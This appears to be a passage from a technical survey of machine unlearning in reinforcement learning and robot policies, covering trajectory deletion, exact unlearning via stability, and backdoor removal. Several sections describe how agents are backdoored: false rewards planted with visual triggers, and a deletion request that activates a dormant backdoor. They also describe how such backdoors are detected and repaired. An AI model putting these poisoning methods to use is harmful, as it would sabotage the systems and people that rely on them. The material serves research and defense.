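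$$w\,Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $w$ a weight. Changing the reward doesn't affect the second term, which may be why the audit still detected 77.3 and 60.1 percent of the two forget sets for TD3PlusBC on Hopper. On Walker2D, random rewards also cost the agents a third of their return.

TrajDeleter's result depends heavily on how long the forgetting phase lasts. On Hopper, average detection was 78.1 percent after 2,000 steps, 52.4 percent after 4,000 and 9.3 percent after 6,000. The weight $\lambda$ mattered less. At 8,000 steps, raising it from 0.25 to 1.5 lowered Hopper detection only from 9.5 to 7.6 percent. At 4,000 steps, the same change reduced detection on Walker2D from 39.7 to 26.0 percent but also lowered the return from 3,923 to 3,238. An operator who continues the forgetting phase until the audit stops detecting trajectories can no longer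 treat the audit as an independent check.

### Without convergence training, and the PLAS-P exception

Leaving out the second phase, convergence training, lowered Hopper's average return by about 1,300 and Walker2D's by more than 500. For CQL on Walker2D with 1 percent removed, the return fell by 2,712. On Half-Cheetah, however, the average return was slightly higher without convergence training. Detection on the forget set hardly changed on any robot, so the first phase does the forgetting and the second mostly repairs the agent. The experiment doesn't show that the repair comes from matching the old Q-values. Another 2,000 steps of ordinary training on the retain set might work as well, and would not copy estimates from the agent the operator wants to replace.

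TrajDeleter reduced the share of the forget set that the audit detected to 3.5 percent or less in 32 of the 36 combinations of robot, algorithm and removal rate. The four exceptions were all PLAS-P agents, in which the audit still detected 40.5 and 47.5 percent on Hopper and 51.6 and 60.7 percent on Walker2D. The *TrajDeleter* conference slides suggest that the audit struggles when training is unstable. This explanation is as unlikely for Walker2D as for Hopper, because the audit detected at most 4.3 percent of the forget set in PLAS-P agents retrained on Walker2D.

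The design of PLAS-P is another possible explanation. Its policy outputs a compact code, and a decoder trained in advance on the logs turns this code into an action that resembles the recorded ones. If the unlearning update doesn't change the decoder, the agent can choose only among such actions, and few of them may be bad enough. This can't be the full explanation, because BCQ also generates its candidate actions with a model of the logs, and BCQ agents passed. More steps might help in some cases. On Half-Cheetah, detection for PLAS-P was 67.9 percent after 6,000 forgetting steps and fell to 3.5 percent after 8,000. But on Walker2D with 5 percent of the trajectories removed, detection stayed above 56 percent at every tested number of steps.

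### Removing poisoned recordings

*TrajDeleter* also tests the method as a way to repair agents trained on poisoned data. The researchers poisoned 1 or 5 percent of the trajectories by replacing recorded actions with 1.5 times their mean value. The poisoned agents' returns were lower than those of agents trained on clean data by 37.0 percent on Hopper, 7.0 percent on Half-Cheetah and 18.8 percent on Walker2D. After TrajDeleter removed the poisoned trajectories, average returns were within 2 percent of the clean agents' on all three robots.

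This result is better than one would expect from training an agent to take low-value actions in poisoned states, probably because the attack makes the critic overvalue the false actions. The paper describes no change to the recorded rewards, so the critic learns to associate the false actions with rewards that the real actions earned. The forgetting phase then makes the agent avoid the false actions because the critic rates them highly. If the false actions were recorded with the low rewards they would actually earn, the same update could make the agent prefer them.

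The test lacks a comparison with fine-tuning. Most of the logs were clean, so 10,000 more steps on the clean part might have restored much of the return without any forgetting phase. The operator also knew exactly which recordings were bad.

### A deletion request that activates a backdoor

*UBA-ORL* considers an attacker who contributes harmful recordings and also makes the deletion request. The attack uses a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. Here the trigger is a pattern in the robot's sensor readings. The backdoor stays largely dormant after training and becomes active when the provider deletes a batch the attacker chose.

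The paper assumes that the attacker can upload recordings, later have one batch deleted while another stays, and make the trigger appear in the deployed agent's readings. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights or to the provider's algorithms. This form of the attack fails if the provider deletes everything from a contributor at once instead of tracking batches separately, although an attacker with two accounts could probably get around that rule.

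The researchers tested three algorithms on Hopper and Walker2D, turning the trigger on for up to ten consecutive steps. The trigger reduced the return by an average of 10.1 percent before the deletion and 33.5 percent afterward. In these tests the provider retrained from scratch on the remaining data, so even a deletion that fully met the retraining standard activated the backdoor.

A control experiment compared this effect with that of deleting an equal number of clean trajectories. For TD3PlusBC on Hopper, the trigger reduced the agent's return by 173 points before any deletion, by 934 after the provider deleted the attacker's batch, and by 244 after the provider deleted clean trajectories instead. Deleting the attacker's batch had the larger effect in all six configurations.

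The percentages make the attack look somewhat stronger and stealthier than it was. For BCQ on Walker2D, the return with the trigger fell only from 1,822 to 1,777, and most of the apparent activation came from a rise in the return without the trigger, from 1,716 to 2,654. For IQL on Hopper, the trigger already reduced the return by 26.0 percent before the deletion, which an attentive provider might notice. The attacker's recordings also made up a large share of the logs, 10 percent in five configurations and 15 percent in the sixth, and the researchers chose the mix separately for each.

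TrajDeleter replaced retraining in three configurations, and the increase in the trigger's effect was 69 to 91 percent as large as with retraining. This suggests that TrajDeleter reproduces much of what a real deletion does, and the evidence is useful because it comes from behavior and doesn't depend on TrajAuditor. But TrajDeleter also teaches agents to act badly in states like those it deletes, which may account for some of the increase.

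The paper tested no defense. It suggests auditing the agent's response to triggers immediately before and after each deletion, but a provider would first have to know, or guess, what the trigger looks like.

### Robot policies that have no critic

TrajDeleter needs value estimates, which many robots lack because they learn by *behavior cloning*, or imitating recorded human demonstrations. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied deletion from three policies trained this way. ACT predicts the next 50 movements at once, Diffusion Policy generates a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise, and π0.5 is a three-billion-parameter model that handles images, language and actions.

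All three trained on the same 130 demonstrations of a robot arm moving a cup. In 30 of them, the arm releases the cup in the wrong place and it topples. Li and colleagues removed these 30 and tested whether the edited policy acts like a retrained one and whether an auditor can still tell that it trained on the removed demonstrations. Retrained policies also differ from one another, so they trained several and used the usual differences between them as the yardstick. TrajAuditor lacks this two-sided comparison.

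They compared fine-tuning, a "redirect" edit that trains the policy toward correct actions where the bad demonstrations go astray, and training with a reversed loss. The results for ACT were:

| Edit | Gap to retrained actions closed | Membership attack (retrained: 0.64) | Loss on removed data, relative to retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.6% | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Redirect | 24.9% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
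| Reversed loss, strongest setting | −182% | 0.53 | 1.83 |

The redirect edit repaired the behavior, and the edited policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on the real arm, compared with 20 for the retrained policy. However, the membership attack could still identify the removed demonstrations perfectly. The reversed loss stopped the attack but moved the policy's actions farther from those of the retrained policy. It also raised the policy's loss on the removed demonstrations well above the retrained level, from which an auditor could infer that somebody had edited the policy. In two other training runs, the same settings failed to stop the attack.

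When Li and colleagues combined the measurements and compared the edited ACT policies with 19 retrained ones, every edited policy was more unusual than all 19. They stress that such a test can disprove a claim of deletion but can't prove one. Task success didn't show whether deletion had worked either. After fine-tuning, π0.5 also succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, but its actions had moved only 4.6 percent of the way toward the retrained policy's, and the attack still worked perfectly.

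### A guarantee for the simplest decision problem

A formal guarantee is available when there is only one state. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, a different team from the one that introduced environment unlearning, consider an agent that must pick one of $m$ options from a log of past choices and rewards. It picks the option with the highest cautious score,

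$$\hat\mu(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\tau)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average recorded reward, $N(a)$ the number of records and $\tau$ a confidence setting.

One way to delete records, called *rollback*, is to subtract them from the stored counts and totals and recompute the scores. This gives the same choice as retraining without them. Suppose there are ten options, $\tau = 0.1$, and one option has 100 records with an average reward of 0.8. Its score is 0.65. Deleting 75 of these records without changing the average lowers the score to 0.50. The agent then switches to an option with a score of 0.60 because it has less evidence about the first option, not because it has learned to prefer bad options.

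The alternative is to add random noise to the scores, enough to hide the influence of the deleted records. For any set of options $O$, the result must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned choice} \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained choice} \in O] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two choices exchanged, where the retrained choice goes through the same noise procedure with nothing to delete. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make the two hard to tell apart. Ye, Wang and colleagues find that noise gives better decisions when the deleted records concern the best option and the privacy requirement is fairly loose. Otherwise, rollback is better. They need the logs to cover only the best option well enough, a much weaker condition than the one in TrajDeleter's theorem.

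A neural network has no counts from which an operator can subtract a customer's records, so rollback doesn't work for the robots above. The analysis also assumes that which records are deleted doesn't depend on their rewards. Real requests may break this assumption: if customers who had bad experiences are more likely to ask for deletion, the remaining records make an option look better than it is.

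## Exact removal of a user's experience

Rollback, the bandit method of subtracting deleted records, can't fully remove a user's influence from an online agent, because that user's records also affected which data the agent collected later. Suppose a shop's recommender offered a lamp to its third customer, who bought it, and then offered the lamp to the next fifty. If the third customer asks for deletion, the operator can subtract that sale. But without it, the recommender might have offered the next fifty customers a chair, and the log would contain their responses to the chair instead.

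### Later data that depends on the deleted user

Part of the difficulty of exact removal already exists for predictors, as Ullah and Arora (2023) explain using gradient descent in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*. After the first training step, the operator can subtract the deleted example's gradient and get exactly the step that training would have taken without it. But that step leads to different weights, so the second step requires recomputing the gradients of all remaining examples at those weights. The operator of a predictor can still do this from the stored examples, but an online agent with different weights would also have taken different actions, and the operator has no record of how later users would have responded to them.

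In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) measured how much this matters for a simulated delivery robot that three people correct in turn. The robot imitates corrections instead of learning from reward, but each person still corrects a robot that the others have shaped. The people are scripted, so the researchers could rerun the whole deployment without one of them and use the result as a reference.

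When people took over control completely, the remaining sessions depended little on the removed person's. Retraining on them in their original order brought the robot as close to the reference as random variation in training allows. When people only nudged the robot, so that 70 percent of each recorded action was still its own, the same procedure left it 1.5 times as far from the reference as random variation would explain. The remaining corrections still contained habits that the removed person had taught the robot. Rebuilding these corrections from the log helped only partly, because the removed person had also changed the situations in which the others stepped in.

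### Why retraining one shard is not enough

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known method for speeding up exact unlearning in predictors. It divides the training set into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Deleting an example affects only one shard, so the operator retrains only that shard's model, starting from a checkpoint saved before the example was used. With 20 shards, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the larger ImageNet collection, it was only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points.

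The method requires that an example in one shard has no effect on the models trained on other shards. Agents trained offline can meet this condition because their logs are fixed, although voting at every step may combine two workable routes into one that fails. But if 20 online agents vote on what to recommend, a customer whose data is in the first shard can change the result of a vote, which changes the responses recorded in the other 19 shards. Retraining the first agent doesn't remove that influence from the other 19 agents.

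The operator could instead give each agent its own customers and never let the agents vote. This restores isolation between shards, but every agent has to make the same beginner's mistakes. Learning algorithms of this kind typically lose an amount of reward proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ users. With $k$ separate agents, the total loss is proportional to

$$k\sqrt{T/k} = \sqrt{kT},$$

so 20 shards make it about 4.5 times as large. Within the affected shard the original problem also remains, because the retrained agent would have made different recommendations to the customers who came after the deleted one.

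### Total-variation stability

Nguyen-Tang and Arora aim for the exact guarantee described earlier, in which a dummy takes the deleted user's place. To achieve it with little computation, they use an algorithm whose random output depends very little on any one user, so the later recommendations would likely have been the same with the dummy.

The *total-variation distance* between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

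$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_{E} |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

A learning algorithm $A$ is *$\rho$-TV-stable* if $\mathrm{TV}(A(Z), A(Z')) \le \rho$ for any two user sequences $Z$ and $Z'$ of equal length that differ in one user. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) introduced the use of this property for exact unlearning and applied it to predictors.

A small example shows why stability saves work. Suppose training with a customer's data produces policy X with probability 0.50 and policy Y otherwise, while training without it produces X with probability 0.45. The distance between the two distributions is 0.05. When she asks for deletion, an operator who has Y keeps it. An operator who has X keeps it with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to Y. The probability of ending up with X is then $0.50 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, the same as if her data had never been used, and the policy changes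 in only 5 percent of cases. This rule is a *maximal coupling*, because no rule can produce the right distribution with fewer changes.

If removing a user's data leaves the policies unchanged, later users would have received the same recommendations without it, so their recorded responses can also be kept.

### Noisy counts in a binary tree

The algorithm works in a *tabular* environment, one with few enough states and actions to list in a table. Each user takes part in one episode of $H$ steps. For every combination of step, state and action, the agent records how often it occurred, how often each state came next and how much reward resulted. It adds each user's counts and rewards to running totals and computes the next policy from these totals alone.

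Nguyen-Tang and Arora add random noise to the totals, and the policy depends only on these noisy totals. If they added noise to each user's counts, it would accumulate over a million users. Adding separate noise to each running total would avoid this, but deleting an early user would then shift almost a million noisy totals, and any of these shifts could force a change of policy.

A binary tree limits both problems. With eight users, the tree has a node for each user, each pair (1–2, 3–4 and so on), each group of four and all eight. Each node stores a clean total and a noisy total, which differ by one draw of Gaussian noise. To get the counts after user 7, the agent adds the noisy totals for users 1–4, users 5–6 and user 7, so the result contains three draws of noise. Deleting user 3 affects only four nodes: 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. With a million users, a running total contains at most about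 20 draws, and a deletion affects about 21 of two million nodes.

The standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma = \frac{B\sqrt{\log_2 T}}{\sqrt{2}\,\rho},$$

where $T$ is the number of users and $B$ limits how far one user's counts can differ from another's. Halving $\rho$ therefore doubles the noise. (Nguyen-Tang and Arora use $B = \sqrt{3H}$, which is the greatest length of a single user's list of counts. Two users can differ in up to $6H$ entries, so the noise should probably be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.)

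The agent chooses actions with a version of UCB-VI, an established algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions so that the agent explores them. Nguyen-Tang and Arora enlarge the bonus to allow for the noise. The agent assigns an action the highest possible value until the noisy count for that action passes a threshold.

### Keep, reflect or recompute

When a user asks for deletion, the operator replaces her counts with the dummy's and goes up the tree from her node to the top. At each node, the operator corrects the clean total $v$ to $v'$ and then checks whether the old noisy total $\tilde v$ can stay. It stays with probability

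$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{f(\tilde v;\, v', \sigma)}{f(\tilde v;\, v, \sigma)}\right),$$

where $f(\cdot\,;\, v, \sigma)$ is the Gaussian density with mean $v$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose a node's clean count is 100 visits, its noisy count is 108 and $\sigma$ is 10. The deleted customer made one of the visits and the dummy made none, so the clean count becomes 99. A noisy count of 108 is slightly less likely with a clean count of 99 than with 100, so it stays with probability 0.92. A noisy count of 95 would always stay.

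If every noisy total on the path stays, every policy stays too, and the deletion is complete. If one fails the check, the operator reflects it to the other side of the new mean, so 108 becomes $99 + 100 - 108 = 91$, which is as far below 99 as 108 was above 100. The policies that depended on the old value are then invalid, and the agent has to relearn from the first user after that node. If user 3 of eight is deleted, the agent relearns from user 4 after a failure at her own node, or from user 5 after a failure at node 1–4.

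For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the expected cost of a deletion, as a fraction of retraining from scratch, is about

$$\rho\sqrt{\ln T} = 0.05 \times \sqrt{13.8} \approx 0.19,$$

ignoring constants. With its constants, the theorem limits the probability of recomputation to $\rho\sqrt{2\log_2 T}$, or 32 percent. The proof gives up a factor of 2 along the way, so the same argument supports about 16 percent. Even then, an operator who handles requests one at a time would do the work of a full retraining roughly every six requests, and retraining once could have covered all six together.

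Missing data is a more serious problem than computation. Relearning from user 4 onward requires that user's responses to recommendations she never received. The proof assumes these can be looked up in her response tree, but a shop has recorded only one path through that tree. Pathak and Krishna make the same point about their robot, whose operator can't ask everybody to repeat weeks of corrections. A good simulator would help. New customers from the same population could probably also replace the old ones, on average, but the shop would have to serve them with policies from an early stage of training. The method therefore makes the problem arise much less often, but doesn't solve it when it does.

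The guarantee also assumes that requests don't depend on the algorithm's random choices. A customer who asks for deletion because of an embarrassing recommendation breaks this assumption, since the noise may have caused the recommendation. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that sharding's guarantee also fails when people choose what to delete after seeing the models' outputs. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) explains that such requests can leave the remaining records divided among the shards in a way that a fresh random split would be unlikely to produce.

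### Regret and the price of a small ρ

A smaller $\rho$ makes recomputation rarer, but the extra noise makes the agent learn more slowly. Nguyen-Tang and Arora measure this by *regret*, the total return that the agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that followed the best policy from the start:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^*(s_1^t) - V^{\pi^t}(s_1^t)\right).$$

Here $s_1^t$ is the state in which user $t$ starts, $V^*$ is the expected return of the best policy from there, and $V^{\pi^t}$ is that of the policy the agent actually used. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of their algorithm is at most

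$$H^2\sqrt{SAT} + H^3S^2A + \frac{H^{2.5}S^2A}{\rho},$$

up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. They also prove that in the hardest environments every $\rho$-TV-stable algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

$$H\sqrt{SAT} + \frac{HSA}{\rho}.$$

The stability requirement adds the terms with $\rho$. The intuition for the lower bound is that if one user can shift the agent's output probabilities by at most $\rho$, it takes on the order of $1/\rho$ users to move the agent away from a bad action, and each of them may receive that action in the meantime.

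For a small environment with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, a million users and $\rho = 0.05$, the terms are as follows, without constants and logarithms:

| Source of regret | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 632,000 | 63,000 |
| Start-up phase | 400,000 | none |
| Stability | 2,530,000 | 8,000 |

The agent could lose at most 10 million units of reward, one at every step. Stability could reduce the reward by a quarter of that amount or by less than a thousandth of it, and we can't tell which from the theory. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call the algorithm nearly optimal because both bounds depend on $T$ and $\rho$ in the same way, but the stability terms differ by a factor of $H^{1.5}S$, which is 316 here.

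They also calculate that stability adds nothing to the order of the regret if $\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{HS^3A/T}$. In this example that threshold is 0.2, and using it raises the expected computation for a deletion to 74 percent of that for retraining. With 100 million users, the threshold would be 0.02 and the computation would fall to about 9 percent. The method therefore works best for a service with few states and a very long history.

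The constants in the proof are a further obstacle. In the example with $\rho = 0.05$, $\sigma$ is about 346 visits. For a guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability, the agent treats an action as untested until its noisy count reaches about 80,000. A million episodes average only 25,000 visits for each combination of step, state and action, so most actions would never reach the threshold. An operator could lower the threshold without losing the deletion guarantee, which comes from the tree and holds for any rule that computes policies from the noisy totals. But the regret bound would no longer apply, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora report no experiments showing how well such an agent would learn.

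### Online learning, bandits and differential privacy

Related guarantees take less computation when later data doesn't depend on the deleted user. Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal (2025), in *Online Learning and Unlearning*, study a model that takes one gradient step for each new example and receives deletion requests in between. They assume that the examples are fixed in advance, whatever the model does. Under suitable conditions on the loss, the effect of a deleted example shrinks with every later step. If the loss's curvature varies by at most a factor of 100, each step multiplies the effect by at most 99/101, and after 500 steps less than 0.005 percent remains. The operator adds a little noise to hide what remains and doesn't have to recompute anything. The guarantee is approximate and covers only outputs after the deletion. For the recommender, the effect of an early sale can grow instead,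 because the sale changes what the next fifty customers see.

Rollback in the bandit study by Ye and colleagues also relies on data fixed in advance. The tree algorithm, too, subtracts the deleted records from the noise-free totals. It needs noise only because an online agent's other records might have been different without the deleted ones.

*Differential privacy* uses similar noise for a different purpose. It limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output, whether or not that person asks for deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a small influence still remains, whereas exact unlearning has to remove all of it.

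Stability alone guarantees even less than strict differential privacy. An algorithm that publishes a customer's full record with probability 0.05 and otherwise ignores it is 0.05-TV-stable, but it violates strict differential privacy at any setting. In the tree algorithm, the Gaussian noise also gives every user some privacy, since the proof of stability uses a variant of differential privacy.

Privacy and stability also add similar amounts of regret. Chowdhury and Zhou (2021), in *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, found that privacy adds a separate, lower-order term to the regret when a trusted central agent adds the noise, but multiplies the regret when each user's data must be protected before it leaves their device. For the central case, Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, give an additional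 regret term of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\rho = \varepsilon$, the additional regret from stability is smaller by a factor of only $\sqrt{H}$. The lower bound for stability also has the same form as one in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (2020). Nguyen-Tang and Arora say they had to repair the proof of that earlier bound.

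### Larger environments and neural networks

The tree has to store the whole history. In the example with 10 states, each node holds 4,800 clean and 4,800 noisy numbers, so a tree for a million users holds about 20 billion numbers, which take up roughly 160 gigabytes. The operator also has to keep every remaining user's counts so that it can delete them later, which partly conflicts with the aim of protecting privacy.

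Realistic environments are much larger. Nguyen-Tang and Arora motivate their work with a recommender whose state is the last few items a customer selected. With 100 items and a memory of two selections, there are 10,000 states and 100 actions. For $H = 10$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the stability term in the lower bound is 200 million, while the total reward from a million customers is at most 10 million. This is a worst case, and a real shop has structure that an algorithm could exploit, but an algorithm that relies on a table of counts does not.

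One way to exploit such structure is to describe each state and action by a few features and assume that rewards and transitions depend linearly on them. *Towards Optimal Differentially Private Regret Bounds in Linear MDPs* (Sahu, 2025) shows that differentially private learning already works in this setting. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suggest that sums over features could replace the counts in the tree, but they have no result for this.

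Deep networks have no such compact set of totals. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* notes that its procedure still gives exact unlearning for a neural network whenever it doesn't need to recompute, if training uses sums over examples. That result is for predictors trained on a fixed dataset. Nobody has yet shown that a deep reinforcement learning agent can learn well with enough noise to make recomputation rare. When recomputation is needed, the agent's operator needs the same missing responses from later users.

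## Removing a task or a behavior pattern from a control agent

A company that buys a trained agent may want to remove a behavior that it can't specify with a list of users or recordings. The company has the network but not the training data, and knows only that the agent sometimes misbehaves. Backdoors are a well-studied case. For example, an agent with a backdoor plays an Atari game well until a small patch appears in a corner of the screen, then plays badly enough to lose.

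### Finding the trigger and repairing the network

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, remove such backdoors without knowing what the trigger looks like. They need the policy, its value network and a clean copy of the environment. The method exploits the way attackers implant a backdoor, which is to give the agent a very high false reward for a bad action whenever the trigger is visible. The value network learns from these false rewards too, so it overestimates states that contain the trigger. BIRD therefore searches for the change $\Delta$ to the agent's input that raises the value estimates most:

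$$\max_{\Delta} \ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s + \Delta)\, Q(s + \Delta, a)\Big].$$

Two penalties keep $\Delta$ small and compact, like a patch that an attacker could use.

To check whether the result is a real trigger, BIRD adds it to the screen and measures the true return. A clean agent's return should stay about the same, while a backdoored agent's should fall sharply. On ten agents per game, five of them backdoored, this test was perfect for a team playing StarCraft and nearly perfect for the Atari game Qbert. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated humanoid tries to get past another, the F1 score was only 0.667, the same as if all ten agents had been labeled backdoored.

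Chen and colleagues found that retraining the agent under the true reward with the recovered patch on the screen taught it to cope with that patch but not with the real one, unless the two were very similar. However, both patches strongly activated many of the same neurons. BIRD therefore records which neurons are most active when the recovered patch is visible, sets the weights of the top 10 to 30 to zero, and then retrains the whole network. During retraining, the patch appears from time to time. A limit on the KL divergence from the original policy preserves ordinary play, since some of the most active neurons are probably needed for it too.

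The table gives average scores for Breakout and Qbert and win rates for You-Shall-Not-Pass. "Fine-tuned" agents had more training in the clean environment.

| Agent | Breakout: clean | Breakout: trigger | Qbert: clean | Qbert: trigger | You-Shall-Not-Pass: clean | You-Shall-Not-Pass: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 298 | 8 | 13,488 | 150 | 52.8% | 16.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 317 | 11 | 13,151 | 173 | 53.5% | 18.4% |
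| After BIRD | 320 | 269 | 13,389 | 12,694 | 48.2% | 46.7% |

Most of the improvement came from resetting the neurons. When the trigger was present, the StarCraft team won 90.7 percent of its games with the reset and 6.7 percent without it. The repair also made some results worse, such as the Space Invaders score without the trigger, which fell from 610 to 529.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, looks for backdoors that are triggered by an opponent's sequence of moves. It trains a second agent, the prober, to provoke the suspect agent. The prober's reward is the negative of the suspect's reward. The prober acts for 10 to 40 steps and then stands still for 50 more, because a backdoored humanoid takes a while to fall over. If the suspect's rewards collapse, the prober has found a working trigger, though it often looks different from the one the attacker planted.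 With probers started from several random seeds, the method correctly sorted 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game.

To repair a suspect agent, Guo and colleagues take the runs in which it failed, replace each of its actions with one that earns a high return, and train the agent to imitate these corrected runs together with normal ones. The resulting win rate was at least 3 percent higher than with a simpler fine-tuning defense.

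PolicyCleanse works only in competitive games, but it doesn't need the value network, which an attacker could withhold or replace with a clean one. Both methods teach the agent what to do when the trigger appears, which explains why they preserve so much of its performance. Their results show that the agent now copes with the trigger, but not that its network resembles one that was never poisoned.

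### Guards that leave the backdoor in place

Two defenses from 2026 block the bad behavior while the agent runs and leave its weights alone. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the agent's action probabilities $p_{t,k}$ at each step $t$ with their mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean runs:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

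When this score is unusually high for five steps in a row, the guard starts overriding the agent's action with probability 0.5, substituting the most common action at that point in clean runs.

Yu and colleagues also retested BIRD. Against the usual attacks, it recovered 88 percent of the performance lost to the trigger. That fell to 64 percent against an attack that keeps its false rewards within normal bounds, presumably because the value estimates no longer reveal the trigger. BehaviorGuard recovered 105 and 109 percent, respectively.

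Figures above 100 percent are somewhat suspect. In Breakout, the guarded agent scored 518 with the trigger present, while the original agent scored 445 without it. It is odd that the substitute actions would improve on normal play, since they depend only on the step number, not on what is on the screen. It may help that Atari games run almost identically each time, so a guard of this kind could do much worse in a less predictable environment.

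*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches a simulator for opponent moves that make the agent fail. If a real opponent later makes similar moves, the system plans a few steps ahead and picks a safer action instead of using a fixed substitute. In contests between humanoids, this raised the win rate from 35 to 53 percent.

A guard suits an owner who can't retrain the agent or even inspect its weights. It doesn't satisfy a request for removal, because anyone who copies the network without the guard still gets the backdoor.

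### Training on under a corrected reward

The fine-tuned agents in the table had more training under the true reward, which penalizes the backdoor behavior, but the backdoor remained almost intact. A corrected reward changes behavior only in situations the agent encounters during training. The trigger never appeared in the clean environment, so the agent never took the bad action there and never received the penalty.

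A habit the agent displays all the time is easier to remove, at least with Q-learning. Suppose an operator used to give the cart a reward of 1 for driving past a scanner and now gives none. If each visit moves the estimated value of driving past the scanner a tenth of the way toward the new reward, the estimate is $0.9^n$ after $n$ visits. After seven visits, it falls below the value of an alternative route worth 0.5.

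Policy-gradient training can take much longer, because it judges each action against the average return. An agent that shows the old habit 99 percent of the time has an average return close to what the habit earns, so the habit looks about average even when the new reward makes it a poor choice. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the network's preference for it. In the simplest case, with one state and two actions, the preference grows at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, as in the earlier discussion of relearning speed. Adding up the time from a starting preference of $-L$ until both actions are equally likely gives

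$$\int_{-L}^{0} \frac{dz}{p(1-p)} = \int_{-L}^{0} \left(2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}\right) dz = 2L + e^{L} - e^{-L}.$$

This comes to 13 units of training time if the agent initially takes the better action 10 percent of the time, 108 units at 1 percent and 1,013 units at 0.1 percent. Below a few percent, an alternative that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to replace the penalized action. Doubling the penalty only halves the time.

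Exploration almost never finds a better behavior that requires several unfamiliar moves in a row. A cart that picks one of four directions at random in 10 percent of its steps takes any particular unfamiliar direction 2.5 percent of the time. If a new route yields a reward only after four such moves, the cart will complete it about once in 2.6 million attempts. The operator would do better to demonstrate the route or to start some runs partway along it.

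Published results on retraining backdoored agents don't all agree. Yu and colleagues used retraining as a baseline, and their agent's score in Breakout with the trigger present rose from 33 to 309. In Space Invaders, the agent recovered completely. In Pong, the score with the trigger barely changed, from 2.1 to 3.0, and the score without it fell from 16.9 to 7.1. The difference from the fine-tuned agents in the BIRD experiments may come from longer training or from a trigger that appeared during retraining.

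These agents all played under the true reward, so their scores don't show what would happen if the old reward returned. In the two-action example, an agent that has dropped a habit to 1 percent needs the same 108 units to bring it back to even odds, because the agent stores only the preference $z$. A deep network may relearn the habit faster if the new reward only suppressed it. An operator who expects the old reward to return, for instance through customer ratings, should test how quickly the habit comes back before relying on the correction.

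### Removing skills from robot policies

Most recent work on robots concerns policies that imitate demonstrations, so there is no reward to correct. Many of these are *vision-language-action models*, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements of a robot arm. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps the red cup when asked for the blue one. The fault may lie in the part that processes images, the part that links images to words, or the language model that chooses the movements. Correcting only one part can leave the mistake in the others.

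VLA-Forget edits the three parts in that order. It scores each layer by how strongly the layer affects the unwanted behavior and how little it affects everything else. It then trains small add-on weights, called adapters, for the best-scoring layers. The training raises the model's error on examples of the unwanted behavior and preserves its outputs on other examples, including near misses such as similar scenes that call for a legitimate grasp. If the behavior persists, the method adds another layer of the language model and continues.

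Ranjan and Polyzou tested this on OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, using recordings from real robots and a block-pushing task. They compared it with a plain reversed loss and with negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler way to push a model away from unwanted outputs:

| Method | Forgetting score, real-robot data | Task success, real-robot data | Forgetting score, block pushing | Task success, block pushing |
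|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed loss | 93 | 40% | 94 | 22% |
| NPO | 90 | 74% | 92 | 65% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 78% | 95 | 69% |

Reversing the loss removes the behavior by wrecking the policy. Ranjan and Polyzou's method has a real but modest advantage over NPO, given that results typically varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs. The comparison includes neither the original policy nor a retrained one, so it doesn't show how much the edit reduced success or whether the edited robot acts like one that never learned the behavior. Ranjan and Polyzou call the method approximate and say that it doesn't certify erasure.

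The VLA-Forget paper also tests unlearning after *quantization*, which rounds the weights to fewer bits so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding can undo small edits to the weights and bring back the forgotten behavior. VLA-Forget reduced this recovery by 55 percent relative to strong baselines. Operators who plan to compress a model after unlearning should repeat the tests on the compressed version.

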